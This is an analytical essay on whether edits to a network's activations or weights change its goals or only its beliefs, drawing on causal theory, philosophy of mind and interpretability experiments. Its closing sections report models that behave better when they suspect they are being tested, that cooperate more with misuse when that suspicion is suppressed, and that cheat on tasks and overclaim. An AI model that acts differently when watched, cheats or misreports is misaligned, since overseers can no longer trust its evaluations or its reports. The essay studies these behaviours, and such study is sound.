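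Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The chances of getting it are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So the mouse goes right. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, the two chances swap and it starts going left. The mouse also switches if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose.

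In an ordinary causal diagram of this, the mouse's choice influences its position, which influences whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these three variables a second node for its mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Arrows run from the first two mechanism nodes to the decision rule, because changing how slippery the ice is or where the cheese tends to be changes the rule.

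Interventions can happen at two levels. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single trial, after it has settled on a rule, changes its position but gives it no chance to adapt. Changing the ice in every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn to respond to it. The definition concerns interventions on mechanisms.

The same method distinguishes goals from means. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice, so where it ends up matters to it in some way. To find out whether position matters for its own sake, an experimenter can make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position was only a means. The mouse also adapts to changes in the cheese's location, and there is no outcome beyond the cheese to cut off in the same way, so cheese counts as the goal. Kenton and colleagues also require that the mouse stop responding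 to the cheese's location when its choice no longer has any effect. If it kept responding, its rule for choosing would be changing for some reason other than the effects of its choice.

This test matters for the ticket-buying model because an edit could change its beliefs about means without changing its goal. The model's goal may always have been to get travellers to their meetings on time, and the edit may have made it overestimate how late slow trains run. It would then book fast trains without having a new goal. To check, the engineer can tell the model that the meeting has moved to the next day. If its bookings stop responding to journey times, speed was only a means of arriving on time.

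The problem goes deeper if the model's aim is to buy whatever the user asked for. An edit that replaces "cheapest" with "fastest" in its record of the request then changes a belief about the user. It also changes which trains the model selects, so in everyday speech it changes the goal. Both descriptions can be right, as long as they refer to different variables. The edit changed the aim for this booking but not the deeper aim of buying what the user asked for. One way to check this is to ask the edited model what the user requested. If it answers "the fastest", that suggests the change came through the record of the request. If it correctly answers "the cheapest" but books the fastest anyway, the edit is a better candidate for a change in the deeper aim.

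### Networks whose weights no longer change

On this definition, most trained networks are not agents by themselves. An existing thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, similarly. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the learned policy generally does not adapt once training stops.

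Editing such a policy changes the network's behaviour, but under the definition, the only goal belongs to the training process. If the designers froze the toy agent after training, it would keep moving to red even if touching red began to destroy it.

Language models complicate this conclusion because a user can describe a change in consequences in the prompt. If a user tells the ticket-buying model that the booking site now numbers its trains in reverse order, the model may enter a different number to book the same train, with no change to its weights. We can describe this same run as the model adapting its policy or as the model applying a fixed policy to a new input.

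*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Their procedure finds an agent in the mouse example when it is drawn with separate mechanism nodes, but not when it is drawn as an ordinary causal model with the same structure. The paper instead defines goal-directedness within ordinary causal models, where the choice of whether to draw separate mechanism nodes doesn't arise.

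Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer also depends on which variables the diagram includes. If the cheese is missing from the mouse's diagram, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. Similarly, if a diagram of the ticket-buying model includes journey times but omits punctuality, the procedure could label speed as the final goal when it is only a means. The proof that the procedure never mislabels anything assumes, among other things, that agents choose optimally in every situation and never change their rule without something to gain. A trained network is unlikely to meet these strong assumptions exactly.

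Even so, the test can help distinguish a change to the goal from a push on the output, without settling whether a network is an agent. Suppose an edit makes the model enter "3", the number of the fastest train. After learning that the numbers are reversed, the model should still enter "3" if the edit merely pushed the output towards "3", but it should enter the fastest train's new number if the edit changed the goal and left the rest intact.

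This test is in some tension with modularity, because an agent's decision rule is supposed to change when the mechanisms linking its actions to outcomes change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the assumption of independent mechanisms fails for agents. For a goal edit, the policy has to depend on the goal and on the consequences of acting, but the model's representations of fares and trains must not depend on the goal.

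### Whether surgery removes the agent's reasons

Philosophers of psychology faced a related problem before anyone tried to edit a network's goals. In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, John Campbell tried to extend interventionism to mental causes and to address how reasons can be causes. Kaiserman (2018) explains in *Interventionism and mental surgery* that Campbell thought the theory needed amending for this purpose because it requires interventions to be "surgical".

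Woodward's M1 requires an intervention to cut a variable off from its usual causes. This seems harmless for a barometer's needle, but an intention's usual causes include the person's reasons. If someone intends to go to the station because she wants to visit her sister, a surgical change to the intention would make her intend to go to the airport regardless of what she wanted or what she knew about flights. Campbell worries that this suspends her rational agency. The experiment would show what an implanted intention does, and it isn't obvious that an intention formed for reasons does the same.

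One response is that M1 cuts only the links into the intention. Everything downstream can work as usual, so she may still look up flights, pack a bag and leave on time. This may be enough if the question is what an intention causes. A second response is to give up M1 and allow soft interventions, which shift a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. Persuading her that her sister has moved abroad would change her intention through her reasons, but it would also change a belief, so it wouldn't isolate the intention.

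The first response is less convincing when the state consists partly in its sensitivity to reasons. It would be odd to say that the ticket-buying model has the goal of serving this user's wish for speed if it would keep booking fast trains after she had changed her mind. Overwriting the relevant activations on every run makes the model insensitive in this way. So an engineer might ask whether the edited model can still drop the goal when the user gives it a reason to, as well as whether it pursues speed competently. If it can't drop the goal, the edit may have installed something more like a compulsion. That could be what the engineer wanted, but it differs from the change an ordinary instruction makes.

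Campbell later argued that interventions don't fully account for causation in psychology. In *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, a review of Campbell's 2020 book, Lerman (2023) explains that Campbell distinguishes general claims, such as "humiliation causes depression", from singular ones, such as "Sally's humiliation caused her depression". Randomised trials can establish the general claim, but Campbell thinks the singular claim requires tracing the actual mental process, which we do by imagining the other person's situation based on what she said and did. A belief and a desire could justify a decision without having produced it.

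That last point applies to goal edits, because a new goal might make perfect sense of the edited model's bookings without having produced them. Campbell's method of imaginative understanding is a poor guide here, since a network's processes may not resemble human thought, and Lerman doubts whether the method reliably exposes mistakes even about other people. But researchers can trace a network's processes another way, by patching the activations between the edit and the output to see which ones carry the effect.

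### What psychologists can and cannot change

Psychologists can rarely perform surgical interventions. In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, and that researchers have no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. Holding other possible causes fixed also seems realistic only for groups of people, and a result about a group doesn't justify a conclusion about any one member.

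The second difficulty does not arise for networks, because an engineer can repeat a run with and without an edit, and a psychologist cannot do that with a person. The first difficulty still applies, since steering is also soft and often fat-handed.

In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Eronen is more optimistic about treating beliefs as causes, and cites the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's misinformation experiments as an example. People watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat, are later told that the hat was red, and then say it was red when asked about the event. Eronen takes this to be an intervention on a specific belief, with random assignment controlling for other influences.

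The toy agent raises the question of whether such experiments change people's beliefs or only their reports. If the only outcome measured is what people say, the result would be the same if some of them still remembered a black hat and repeated what they had been told. One could check whether the belief changed by testing something else that depends on it, such as how people bet their own money on the colour.

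### Goals that are not separate parts

Eronen mainly aims to show that beliefs and desires can be causes even if nobody could find them as separate brain states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, an approach he called the intentional stance. Suppose Jim says he is going to get coffee. Jane expects him to walk to the kitchen, because he wants coffee and believes there is some there. If he had believed the kitchen had run out, she would have expected him to go to the cafeteria. Critics objected that beliefs of this kind are useful for prediction but don't cause anything.

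Eronen replies that interventionism requires very little of a cause. If some suitable change to Jim's belief would change where he goes, the belief is a cause, whether or not it corresponds to any one thing in his head. He compares beliefs to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern in the difference between low air pressure near Iceland and high pressure near the Azores. Its relation to the movements of individual particles is too complicated to work out, but climate scientists treat the oscillation as real because they can detect it in many independent ways.

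On this view, we can treat beliefs and desires as real causes if they allow successful prediction on a large scale, can be detected by independent methods, and satisfy the interventionist requirements. Eronen adds that many different combinations of physical states can underlie the same belief. Changing one physical variable may then affect behaviour only when many others have particular values, while the relation between belief and behaviour is much more stable. We have to find out empirically whether a given system has such a stable higher-level pattern, and some systems may have none.

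A network could have a goal without having a "goal neuron" or a single goal direction. The activations that underlie the goal of saving money might differ from one prompt to the next. An edit at one fixed place could then change the goal on some prompts and do something else on others. An engineer can still intervene on the goal without knowing which activations underlie it, by telling the model that the user now wants the fastest train.

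An instruction is therefore a useful standard for judging an edit, provided the instruction works. The edited model should book the same train as the instructed one, look up the same information, make the same trade-offs between an extra hour and an extra £20, and quote the same fares. Its description of what the user asked for may differ, since the instruction changes that and a goal edit need not. These comparisons also provide the independent ways of detecting a goal that Eronen's second condition requires.

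His account makes it easier for a system to have a goal, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can change the goal separately from the system's beliefs. Jane predicts Jim's behaviour from a belief and a desire together. If he unexpectedly walks past the kitchen, she can suppose either that he no longer wants coffee or that he thinks it has run out, and she can find out which only from his other behaviour.

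### Where there is no separable goal

Sometimes no further behaviour could show whether an agent's goal or its belief has changed. Take an even simpler agent with the equations r := R and A := r. It has no variable for a goal, and only A depends on r. If an engineer rewires it to follow blue, she can describe the result as an agent with a new goal or as an agent with a wrong belief about red, and no intervention on the agent would give different results under the two descriptions. More evidence would not help, because the agent has no feature that would make "the goal changed and the belief did not" true and the reverse false.

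In the original toy agent, by contrast, the claim is false when the engineer copies b into r. That agent has a goal, which is still red, and its reports and its choice of which object to keep can show this.

A third possibility is that a system's goal can't change alone, as in the earlier example of a model that registers individual fares only when its goal is to save money. An edit may change this model's goal, but it takes another experiment to show that the bookings changed because of the new goal and not because the model stopped registering fares. If the engineer can restore the fare information with a second edit while keeping the new goal in place, she can measure the new goal's effect by itself. That experiment is impossible if every state of the network that counts as having the new goal also lacks the fare information.

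In that case, "the effect of changing only the goal" is undefined for this network if we accept only possibility-constrained interventions. A setting intervention would avoid this restriction, but no pattern of activations would correspond to the new goal combined with the old belief.

Philosophers of language disagree about whether a claim about something that doesn't exist is false. Bertrand Russell counted "the present King of France is bald" as false, while P. F. Strawson counted it as neither true nor false. In a report on a network, calling a claim about a nonexistent goal false can mislead readers. If an engineer says it is false that her edit changed the model's goal, most people will conclude that the model still has its old goal. If the model has no separable goal, that conclusion is as mistaken as the original claim.

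She can still report her findings without using the word "goal". For example, she can say that after the edit, the model's bookings followed journey times on 95 of 100 timetables, that it picked the right train when she reversed the numbering, and that the fares it quoted stayed correct. Another engineer could check each of these claims, whether or not the model has anything that should be called a goal.

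## Experiments said to change a goal, and what each one shows

Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported in a blog post that they had changed a network's goals while it ran, in one case by overwriting a single activation. The network moved a mouse through mazes that contained cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) expanded the post into a paper with the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*.

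### One edited activation in a maze

Other researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning, always with the cheese in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes walks past it towards the top right corner. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, three distances (such as how far the cheese is from the corner) predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse will reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it will. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the surroundings determine which one it pursues.

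About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that maps onto the maze. In eleven of them, the activations are high where the cheese is. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the mouse go to the matching place in the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked well near the usual route to the top right and less well elsewhere.

Mini and colleagues measured the effect as the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path to a target square. In 13 × 13 mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other mechanisms for seeking cheese. They tested the edits in mazes without cheese to reduce noise, so the target square had no real cheese to compete with.

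In another experiment, the researchers tested what the channels carry by replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should redirect the mouse when it isn't. The table gives the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves over 30 mazes.

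| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered only for the cheese channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But patching them had about 70% as much effect when the cheese was in the same place, so they seem to carry other information too. The figures were a bit weaker than Turner expected. An average over all squares can hide a large change at a few important ones. Mini and colleagues later looked only at the squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Over 200 mazes, patching changed the most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else and in 11% when it was in the same place.

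The blog post describes these edits as changes to the network's "runtime goals", and the paper uses the term "retargetable goal representations". In a maze, "the goal" can mean either what the mouse wants or the square where that thing is. The experiments show that the channels track the cheese's location. A belief edit explains the results at least as well as a goal edit, because a mouse that wants cheese but is wrong about where the cheese is would also go to the edited spot.

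The mouse responds to patched-in cheese locations much as it does to real cheese, which favours the belief explanation. In the experiments by Mini and colleagues, it went to a patched-in location near the top right but ignored one far from the top right. We should expect this if the edit changed where the network represents the cheese as being, but not the conditions under which the mouse pursues cheese.

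### Removing the wish for cheese, or the sight of it

Turner and colleagues also ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference in activations. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" at every step, the mouse ignored the cheese most of the time and headed for the top right. Subtracting random numbers of similar size instead made its movements incoherent.

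Grietzer suggested that the edit might stop the network from detecting cheese at one location, rather than make the mouse lose interest in cheese. If so, the vector should also work in other mazes with cheese in the same place. It did, and it often worked when the cheese was merely nearby. A vector taken from one maze usually did nothing in another where the cheese was elsewhere, but a general loss of interest in cheese would not depend on location. Adding the vector also had little effect, which makes sense if the network could already detect the cheese well.

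If the edit simply hid the cheese, the mouse should move just as it does in the same maze without cheese, but it sometimes moved differently. The edit might still do nothing except hide the cheese imperfectly, because the researchers computed the vector with the mouse on its starting square and then applied it wherever the mouse went.

A commenter on the post suggested considering the same subtraction on the raw image, where it would just delete the picture of the cheese. One could then repeat it at successively later layers. The layer where it stops working might be where the network switches from decoding the image to planning its moves.

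### The exchange under the post

Another reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reader pointed out that moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about the cheese's location, not its motivation.

Grietzer answered that several channels record the cheese's location but seem to start different computations that each encourage the mouse to seek cheese under slightly different conditions. Turner added that he would count a change in where the agent thinks the cheese is as a change in its motivation. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place in the maze, which depends on where the cheese is if there is any. He also argued that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that don't look like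 motivation.

The reader agreed that changing the agent's belief can redirect it, but did not expect this kind of control to scale. If an agent is smart enough and its plans are complicated enough, there may be no reliable way to work out which false belief would produce a general kind of behaviour, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. Other parts of an agent might allow that kind of control, and the reader would call those parts its values. Turner replied that he was less interested in control than in how learned motivations are structured.

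Turner and the reader hardly disagreed about the network, since both thought that editing channel 55 redirects the mouse by changing a record of where the cheese is. Turner can define motivation as he likes, but his definition has the awkward implication that if Jim wants coffee and learns that the kitchen has run out, his motivation has changed, even though he still wants coffee. Most people who read that an edit changed an agent's goals would expect the agent to head for the new target even if it knew where the cheese was. The maze experiments don't establish that, so the reader's objection seems right.

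Editing only channel 55 leaves the cheese's real location in the other ten cheese channels, so in a sense the network still has the correct information when it walks past the cheese. This supports Turner's view, but a network with conflicting records of the cheese's location could also walk past it.

The point about scale suggests testing whether a single edit works in every case. Falsifying the fares can make the ticket-buying model book the fastest train, but each timetable needs different false fares, whereas a single edit to the model's goal should work for all timetables. Similarly, sending the mouse to the nearest dead end by editing channel 55 would require a new edit for every maze. If an engineer has to look up the right answer each time and write it into the network, the edit has probably not changed the network's goal.

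Grietzer's answer raises a harder problem, because if each record of the cheese's location feeds its own kind of pursuit, the network may have no general belief about the cheese that could stay fixed while a goal changed. There is some evidence for this, as editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze, although editing channel 88 had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55. At the time, Turner and colleagues did not understand how later layers use any of these channels.

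The network also outputs an estimate of future reward, which could be a second use of its belief about where the cheese is. If the edit changes that belief, the estimate should rise as the mouse approaches the edited spot, but if the edit changes only what the mouse seeks, the estimate should fall as the mouse walks away from the real cheese.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

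Researchers inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory and found 59 that hold its plans. A high value at a square in one of these "path channels" means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction, sometimes many moves later. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the gap.

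They then edited channels to make the network choose a different move, and counted how often they succeeded over 10,000 moves.

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied to every square for the output | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Paths of boxes and the player | 88.1% |
| Paths of boxes only | 86.3% |
| Paths of the player only | 53.2% |

The last figure is low partly because the player's path channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

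The edits closest to the output succeed most often. The channels in the first row pass the chosen move to the layers that act on it, so editing them is almost the same as choosing the move for the network. A researcher who searched for a goal by success rate alone would select these channels, although they are the worst candidates for one. Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found plans, not goals, and their evidence supports this.

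A false belief could also explain some changes of plan. The network builds its plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it marks obstacles with negative values in the path channels. Writing a negative value at an open square might therefore have the same effect as making the network believe there is a wall there. Eight other channels mostly record where the targets are, and redirecting the network by editing them would raise the same question as channel 55 does.

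Taufeeque and colleagues have worked out much of the planning algorithm, so we can describe a better candidate for a goal edit. Some of the network's weights detect targets and start backward paths from them. Suppose an engineer changed these weights so that the paths started from another kind of square, but left the record of the targets correct. If the network then pushed boxes to those squares on new boards, a mistake about the targets would not explain this behavior.

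One weight edit was tested in a new setting. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it could solve a 40 × 40 level after the weights that extend paths were multiplied by 1.4. This edit changed neither the goal nor what the network represented about the board. It made long paths more stable, so the network could keep track of them and pursue the same goal on the larger board.

### Separate estimates of belief and preference

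None of these experiments measured the network's beliefs separately from its preferences. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. The model receives a 9 × 9 grid as text and has to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal square. At each of 3,194 steps, it writes out its reasoning and then chooses one of four moves.

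They estimated the model's beliefs by training probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. For preferences they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the values that would best explain them. With both estimates, they could split the expected loss from a move into two parts:

expected loss = belief–action gap + value of knowing the true state

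The first part, the belief–action gap, is the loss from not choosing the best move given the estimated belief. The second, the value of knowing the state, is the loss that remains because the belief is uncertain. Suppose that states A and B are equally likely. Going left is worth 10 in A and 0 in B, and going right is worth 0 in A and 6 in B. An agent that knew the state would get 8 on average. An agent that doesn't know the state does best by going left, which is worth 5 on average. If it goes right instead, it gets 3 on average. Its expected loss is 8 − 3 = 5, of which 5 − 3 = 2 is the belief–action gap and 8 − 5 = 3 is the value of knowing the state.

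The table shows the averages over all steps when the model had to choose immediately and when it reasoned first.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit its estimated beliefs and preferences better, even though the probes decoded those beliefs less accurately. On positions left out of their training data, the probes identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

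The estimate of the model's preferences is weak. It predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues fitted the estimate to the model's own moves, and an estimate that predicts those moves better tends to produce a smaller gap. Part of the gap's fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore reflect a better fit rather than a closer link between belief and action.

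Other evidence for a separation doesn't depend on the fitted values. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and asked separately which move it favoured and what its surroundings were. Its favoured move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its six answers about the current state was correct. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. Editing the model's beliefs would not help in those cases if its report reflects the belief it acts on.

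### Why text controlled the action and activations did not

Okcu and colleagues then tried to control the move by editing activations at up to twelve tokens at the end of the reasoning. Adding a vector associated with a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as adding a random vector of the same size. Patching in a few dimensions from another decision never worked. Patching in the entire state of those tokens worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

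Changing the text worked much better. In one test, the model received the prompt from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move. It then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the prompt. Another test inserted a sentence into the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if, at that point, it gave a probability below 0.7 to the move it would otherwise have chosen. When that probability was above 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move in 9.6% of cases.

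Neither method shows a change of goal, and Okcu and colleagues don't claim that it does. The borrowed reasoning was about another situation in the same grid, so it could have misled the model about its position or whether it had the key. The added sentence could have changed the model's view of the best route to the goal square, or it could have worked as a simple instruction. In each case, the model may still have been trying to reach the goal square.

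The failed activation edits are also weak evidence about goals, because the vectors represented moves. Even a vector for "left" that worked would be a poor way to change an agent's goal, since the same goal requires going left in one place and right in another. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the activation edits touched at most twelve tokens, while the borrowed reasoning could run to hundreds, all of which the model could reread. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that the edits they tried don't reliably control the move, and leave open whether the model uses the information at that site.

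### Strengthening a rejected answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) set out to edit beliefs, so their study should be a good example of a belief edit. They gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is New York. What is the capital of France?" and let them reason before answering. Here the model has two candidate answers, Paris from its training and New York from the prompt.

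To measure how strongly each candidate is present, the researchers copy an activation vector from the reasoning into a separate run, where it replaces the activation at "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the continuation mentions Paris, the vector counts as encoding Paris. The "dominance" of Paris is the share of positions and layers whose vectors pass this test.

The intervention added a vector encoding the answer the model had rejected to the activations at regular intervals during the reasoning, then rescaled the result to the activations' original length. An intervention counted as a success if the difference between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction, even if the model's answer stayed the same, so the success rate expected by chance is 50%.

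| Model | Task | Towards the false or implausible answer | Towards the true or plausible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Facts | 85.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Facts | 75.5% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Pronouns | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Pronouns | 82.6% | 71.4% |

The pronoun task is to identify what a word like "it" refers to in an ambiguous sentence. Noise and unrelated vectors had no similar effect, and the intervention could also change the final answer. So these representations influence the model's output.

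It is less clear that these representations are beliefs in the sense that matters for goal edits. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as whatever guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. A representation of New York could guide the response because the model takes New York to be the capital, because it aims to repeat what the user said, or because it is about to write those words. On this definition, changing the model's aim from accuracy to agreement with the user could count as changing its belief.

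In one of their experiments, they told the models either to trust their own knowledge or to treat the user's input as authoritative when the two conflicted. In Gemma, the dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one was −0.01 with the first instruction and −0.49 with the second. In Llama, it fell from 0.26 to 0.12. These instructions mainly change which answer the model should give and offer little new evidence about France. The measure still changed, so it doesn't separate what the model takes to be true from what it is trying to say.

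After strengthening "New York", it would help to ask a question that uses the fact for another purpose, such as which river runs through the French capital. The answer should be a river in New York if the intervention changed which city the model represents as the capital, but still the Seine if it only made the model more likely to write "New York".

### Suppressing the belief that it is a test

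AI developers also edit beliefs on purpose. Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in invented situations to see whether it will deceive people or help with harmful requests. The models can often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. To measure this effect, Anthropic's researchers steer against the model's representation of being in a test and rerun the scenarios.

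In a study that Hua summarises, researchers applied steering vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the vectors came from sparse autoencoder features related to tests, and others came from pairs of sentences that called the same scenario fictional or real. With steering, the model was less likely to say that it was in a test, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose.

Experiments on later models gave similar results. Anthropic repeated its behavioural audits and its tests of deception and sycophancy on Claude Opus 4.6 with the representation suppressed. It found "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made that model more willing to cooperate with misuse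 but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the behavioural effects of test awareness have so far been "only modest".

Suppose a model has always helped with a certain kind of misuse unless it suspected a test. Steering that removes the suspicion makes the model help more often without changing what it cares about. Someone who saw only the behaviour before and after the edit might conclude that steering had damaged the model's values, when it had revealed a value the model already had. Removing the steering vector to repair those values would only restore the suspicion.

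These results don't prove that the model's values stayed the same. "This is a test" combines at least two beliefs, that someone is watching and that nobody will really get hurt. Removing the first might make a model less careful, while removing the second might make it more careful, so the edit is ambiguous in the same way as a change in total cholesterol. That may be one reason why effects differed in both size and direction between models in Abdelnabi and Salem's 2025 experiments, which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews.

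The vector might also change something other than beliefs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports two useful checks on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along a direction that separates tests from ordinary use changed the model's behaviour on three different tasks, and matched random vectors reproduced none of these effects. Steering also made the model worse at telling tests from ordinary use, as an edit to that belief should. But the model became slightly less accurate on general tasks, so the edit's effects were not entirely limited to that belief.

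Asking a model whether it is being tested does not reliably show whether it still believes it is. In the same work, rewording some prompts made the model's answers to that question less accurate than chance, while a probe trained on the original prompts still separated tests from ordinary use almost perfectly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats representing a test, mentioning it and responding to steering as separate things to measure.

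The size of the effect in the newest models is harder to judge. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (November 2026), cheema points out that the card gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

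### A line in the prompt, and a trait put there by training

Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

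A sentence about the situation caused the fall from 34% to 7%, so a change in the model's values is an unlikely explanation, although the sentence may also have hinted at how the model should behave. If an engineer had produced the same fall by editing activations, it would have been easy to conclude that the edit had made the model honest. Results on other tasks confirm that honesty had not improved much. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a coding task that wasn't designed as a trap but had flaws in its scoring, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. These are quick experiments, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but trying other tasks is the right kind of check, because a real change in honesty should carry over to tasks that don't look like tests.

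Researchers can train a trait into a model so that they know in advance it is there. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to write type hints in tests but not in ordinary use. (Type hints are optional notes in Python code on what kind of value a variable holds.) When they steered this model towards "ordinary use", it wrote fewer hints.

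The trained rule is "write type hints if this is a test". Steering could have changed the rule, the model's ability to write type hints, or its belief about whether it was in a test. The table shows how a steered model would behave in a test in each case.

| What the steering changed | Unprompted type hints | Can identify the test | Writes hints when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief | Fewer | No | Yes |
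| The rule | Fewer | Yes | Yes |
| The ability | Fewer | Yes | No |

The drop in type hints is the same in all three rows, so we can't use it to determine which change occurred. A change in belief is the natural explanation, because the researchers chose a direction meant to represent ordinary use. If that is right, the model still has the rule, and steering the other way should make it write hints in ordinary use.

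Before claiming to have edited the trained trait itself, researchers would need to find the second row's pattern in tests unlike those used in training. They should check the second column with a probe as well as a question, because a model can represent that it is being tested without saying so. But the probe might read a copy of the information that the rule doesn't use, so a second trained habit that depends on the same belief would be a better check. If the model had also learned to begin its comments with a date in tests, and still did so after the type hints disappeared, the edit would probably have changed the rule for type hints but not the belief.
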